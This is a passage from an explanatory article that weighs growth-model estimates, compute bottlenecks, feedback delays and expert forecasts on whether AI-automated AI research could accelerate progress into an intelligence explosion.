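| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and even that one starts barely above it.

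The biggest problem is that nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. If research input triples each year, r is 0.37 at the first rate and 2.1 at the second. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

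As with the companies' recent figures, growing compute may have inflated the measured gains. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI and get λ = 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers in one field normally duplicate some of each other's work, so a value above 1 suggests that something else, probably compute, also contributed.

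The available data are often stand-ins for what the growth model requires. Ho and Whitfill use the number of published authors as a proxy for research effort because they have no direct measure of it. Most estimates track the computing needed to train an AI model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to use one. Leaving out gains from later training and better scaffolds causes an error in the opposite direction, making the estimate of r too low.

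Old estimates of the returns to research may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster and efficiency is not improving correspondingly faster, current returns are lower than historical ones.

### How much each new model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition in terms a company could measure. On past trends, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective training compute grows 2.7-fold. If r = 1, progress therefore accelerates when each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

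The recent average seems to be lower. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Over the next 16 index points, self-reported productivity rose to four times the level without AI, or about 9% per point. The true average was probably lower still, given the weaknesses of such surveys.

However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over more than a year would therefore understate what the latest models add. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

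### When some tasks stay with people

The exponent a may not stay constant. If AI makes 80% of research work instantaneous while people do the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits research to five times its old pace. As research nears that limit, further gains in S add almost nothing to R, so a falls towards zero. Progress eventually slows as in the bottom row of the earlier table, though from a pace up to five times as high.

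To avoid this, the share of work that only people can do has to keep shrinking. Tadepalli derives two conditions that must both hold for progress to accelerate. Efficiency must improve fast enough to keep adding AI researchers (r must exceed 1), and the human-only share must shrink fast enough not to hold back everything else. That share never has to reach zero, so in this model AI systems that always remain below human level at some part of research can still drive an acceleration.

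Tadepalli estimates the second condition using METR's time horizon. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting return, which must also exceed 1, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. It is more certain that efficiency is the harder condition to meet, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

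That ranking assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. Choosing the next experiment may take a researcher just an hour, but it requires judgement about research. Models have made little visible progress at that, even as their time horizons have grown rapidly. If judgement keeps lagging, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than the time horizon implies, and the second condition could be the one that fails.

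### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the simple formula leaves this out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If better software keeps adding AI researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher will have fewer and fewer chips.

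How much this slows them depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often use the formula

R = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks to nothing as labour grows, and research can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2, which limits the speed-up from unlimited AI labour to about 30 times. With ρ = −1, the limit would be two.

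In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how readily the inputs can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates range from easy substitution to none at all. According to Chan and colleagues, the data imply that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Greater efficiency would not remove that obstacle, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion.

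An intermediate assumption is that research input rises with the cube root of labour when compute is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises R by only 26%. Here a is one third, so r would have to exceed 3, which is above every central estimate in the table. Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for compute in roughly this way cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Todd uses a similar rule of thumb: a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress about 1.2-fold.

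There are also reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. Engineers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. Better software can reduce the compute that experiments need, and some algorithms need no large experiments. Historical data provide little evidence either way, because training compute grew four- to fivefold a year while staff grew two- to threefold, so the number of chips per researcher rose. Automating research with a fixed stock of chips would instead leave fewer chips per researcher, human or AI.

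Limited compute could also cause a true plateau. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms and T the compute used for training. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays fixed, better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, and capability then stays at T² until T increases. Real algorithms do tend to help more in larger training runs, but perhaps only because companies expected to keep scaling up and looked for algorithms suited to larger runs.

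### Losses and delays between generations

Some of what a better model could contribute never reaches its successor. Its ideas may fail evaluation, or wait for a person to review them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this loss into a "recursive reproduction number":

(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the successor) / increase in difficulty.

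Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, half of that gain reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the effect of the improvement fades over successive cycles. If 80% of the gain reaches the next model, the number is 2.4/2 = 1.2 and the effect grows. A company could therefore raise the number above 1 by reviewing and testing AI's work more efficiently, without a more capable model.

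Separate companies can also cross the threshold of 1 together. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each company's improvements also add 0.4 to the other's research through papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain amplification alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

The delay between an improvement and its effect on research limits how fast the extra progress can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, it cannot double faster than about every 1.9 years, however many researchers or chips the company adds. Only a shorter development cycle or a higher reproduction number would allow faster doubling.

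Feedback can speed up progress substantially even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AI gets to a very high level of capability after 74 years instead of 96. The inputs are invented, so only the pattern is informative. The scenarios also assume that each research approach has a ceiling on what it can achieve. Amplification ends as AI nears that ceiling, unless a new approach raises it.

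Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how delay changes the most extreme forecasts. In continuous growth formulas, capability can reach infinity in finite time, but real systems improve in steps. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

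Training time also affects less extreme forecasts. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make progress ten times as fast after about 17 months. In their calculation, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The third takes 2.6 months, while a large training run can take three months or more. Companies would therefore have to make many of the later gains by improving existing models or by training new ones much faster.

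### Is there a sharp threshold?

In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", designed to understand and modify itself. He thought it would bring benefits only once it had some intelligence to work with, and that true recursive self-improvement would come only after it had significant general intelligence and self-understanding. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would arrive before AI that was great at it, so a gradual speed-up would come first.

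Christiano has been right about the order of events so far: AI systems are speeding up AI research but still need people to direct it. But some self-improvement loops work only when the model is competent enough. The self-improving program STOP got better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5. Gradual progress can also push a × r above 1, so an explosion could still follow a period of mediocre self-improvement.

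If S measures intelligence and every generation takes the same time, this point corresponds to Chalmers's condition that the ability to design successors rises in proportion to intelligence. Open-ended improvement can continue below this point.

The growth models contain a threshold for the strength of the feedback, which depends on the whole research process as well as on the AI's intelligence. In Burtsev's model, amplification starts from zero at the threshold and strengthens smoothly, so a company just above the threshold would look much like one just below it.

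In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the feedback to stay weak and progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, but few can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to find the same solutions. Automated research works best when there is a single measure to improve, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together in one model.

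These are good reasons to expect λ and a to be low, but Lambert does not estimate how low. He also expected a big step forward in 2026, so this year's faster progress does not refute him. His forecast of linear progress rules out an explosion but does not imply a plateau.

### Forecasts

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, the blogger akiranin discusses critic Arun Rao's objection that automating parts of AI research is different from running the entire process. akiranin adds that progress could still plateau after an AI had designed its successor alone.

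Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation of AI research in around 2032. Both forecasts are about how much of the work AI can do, not how fast progress will be.

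In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. Cunningham and colleagues present these figures alongside Clark's forecast, but his could come true without any acceleration. For example, if r is 0.8 and λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 19% longer than the last, even at a company that had removed every person from its research.
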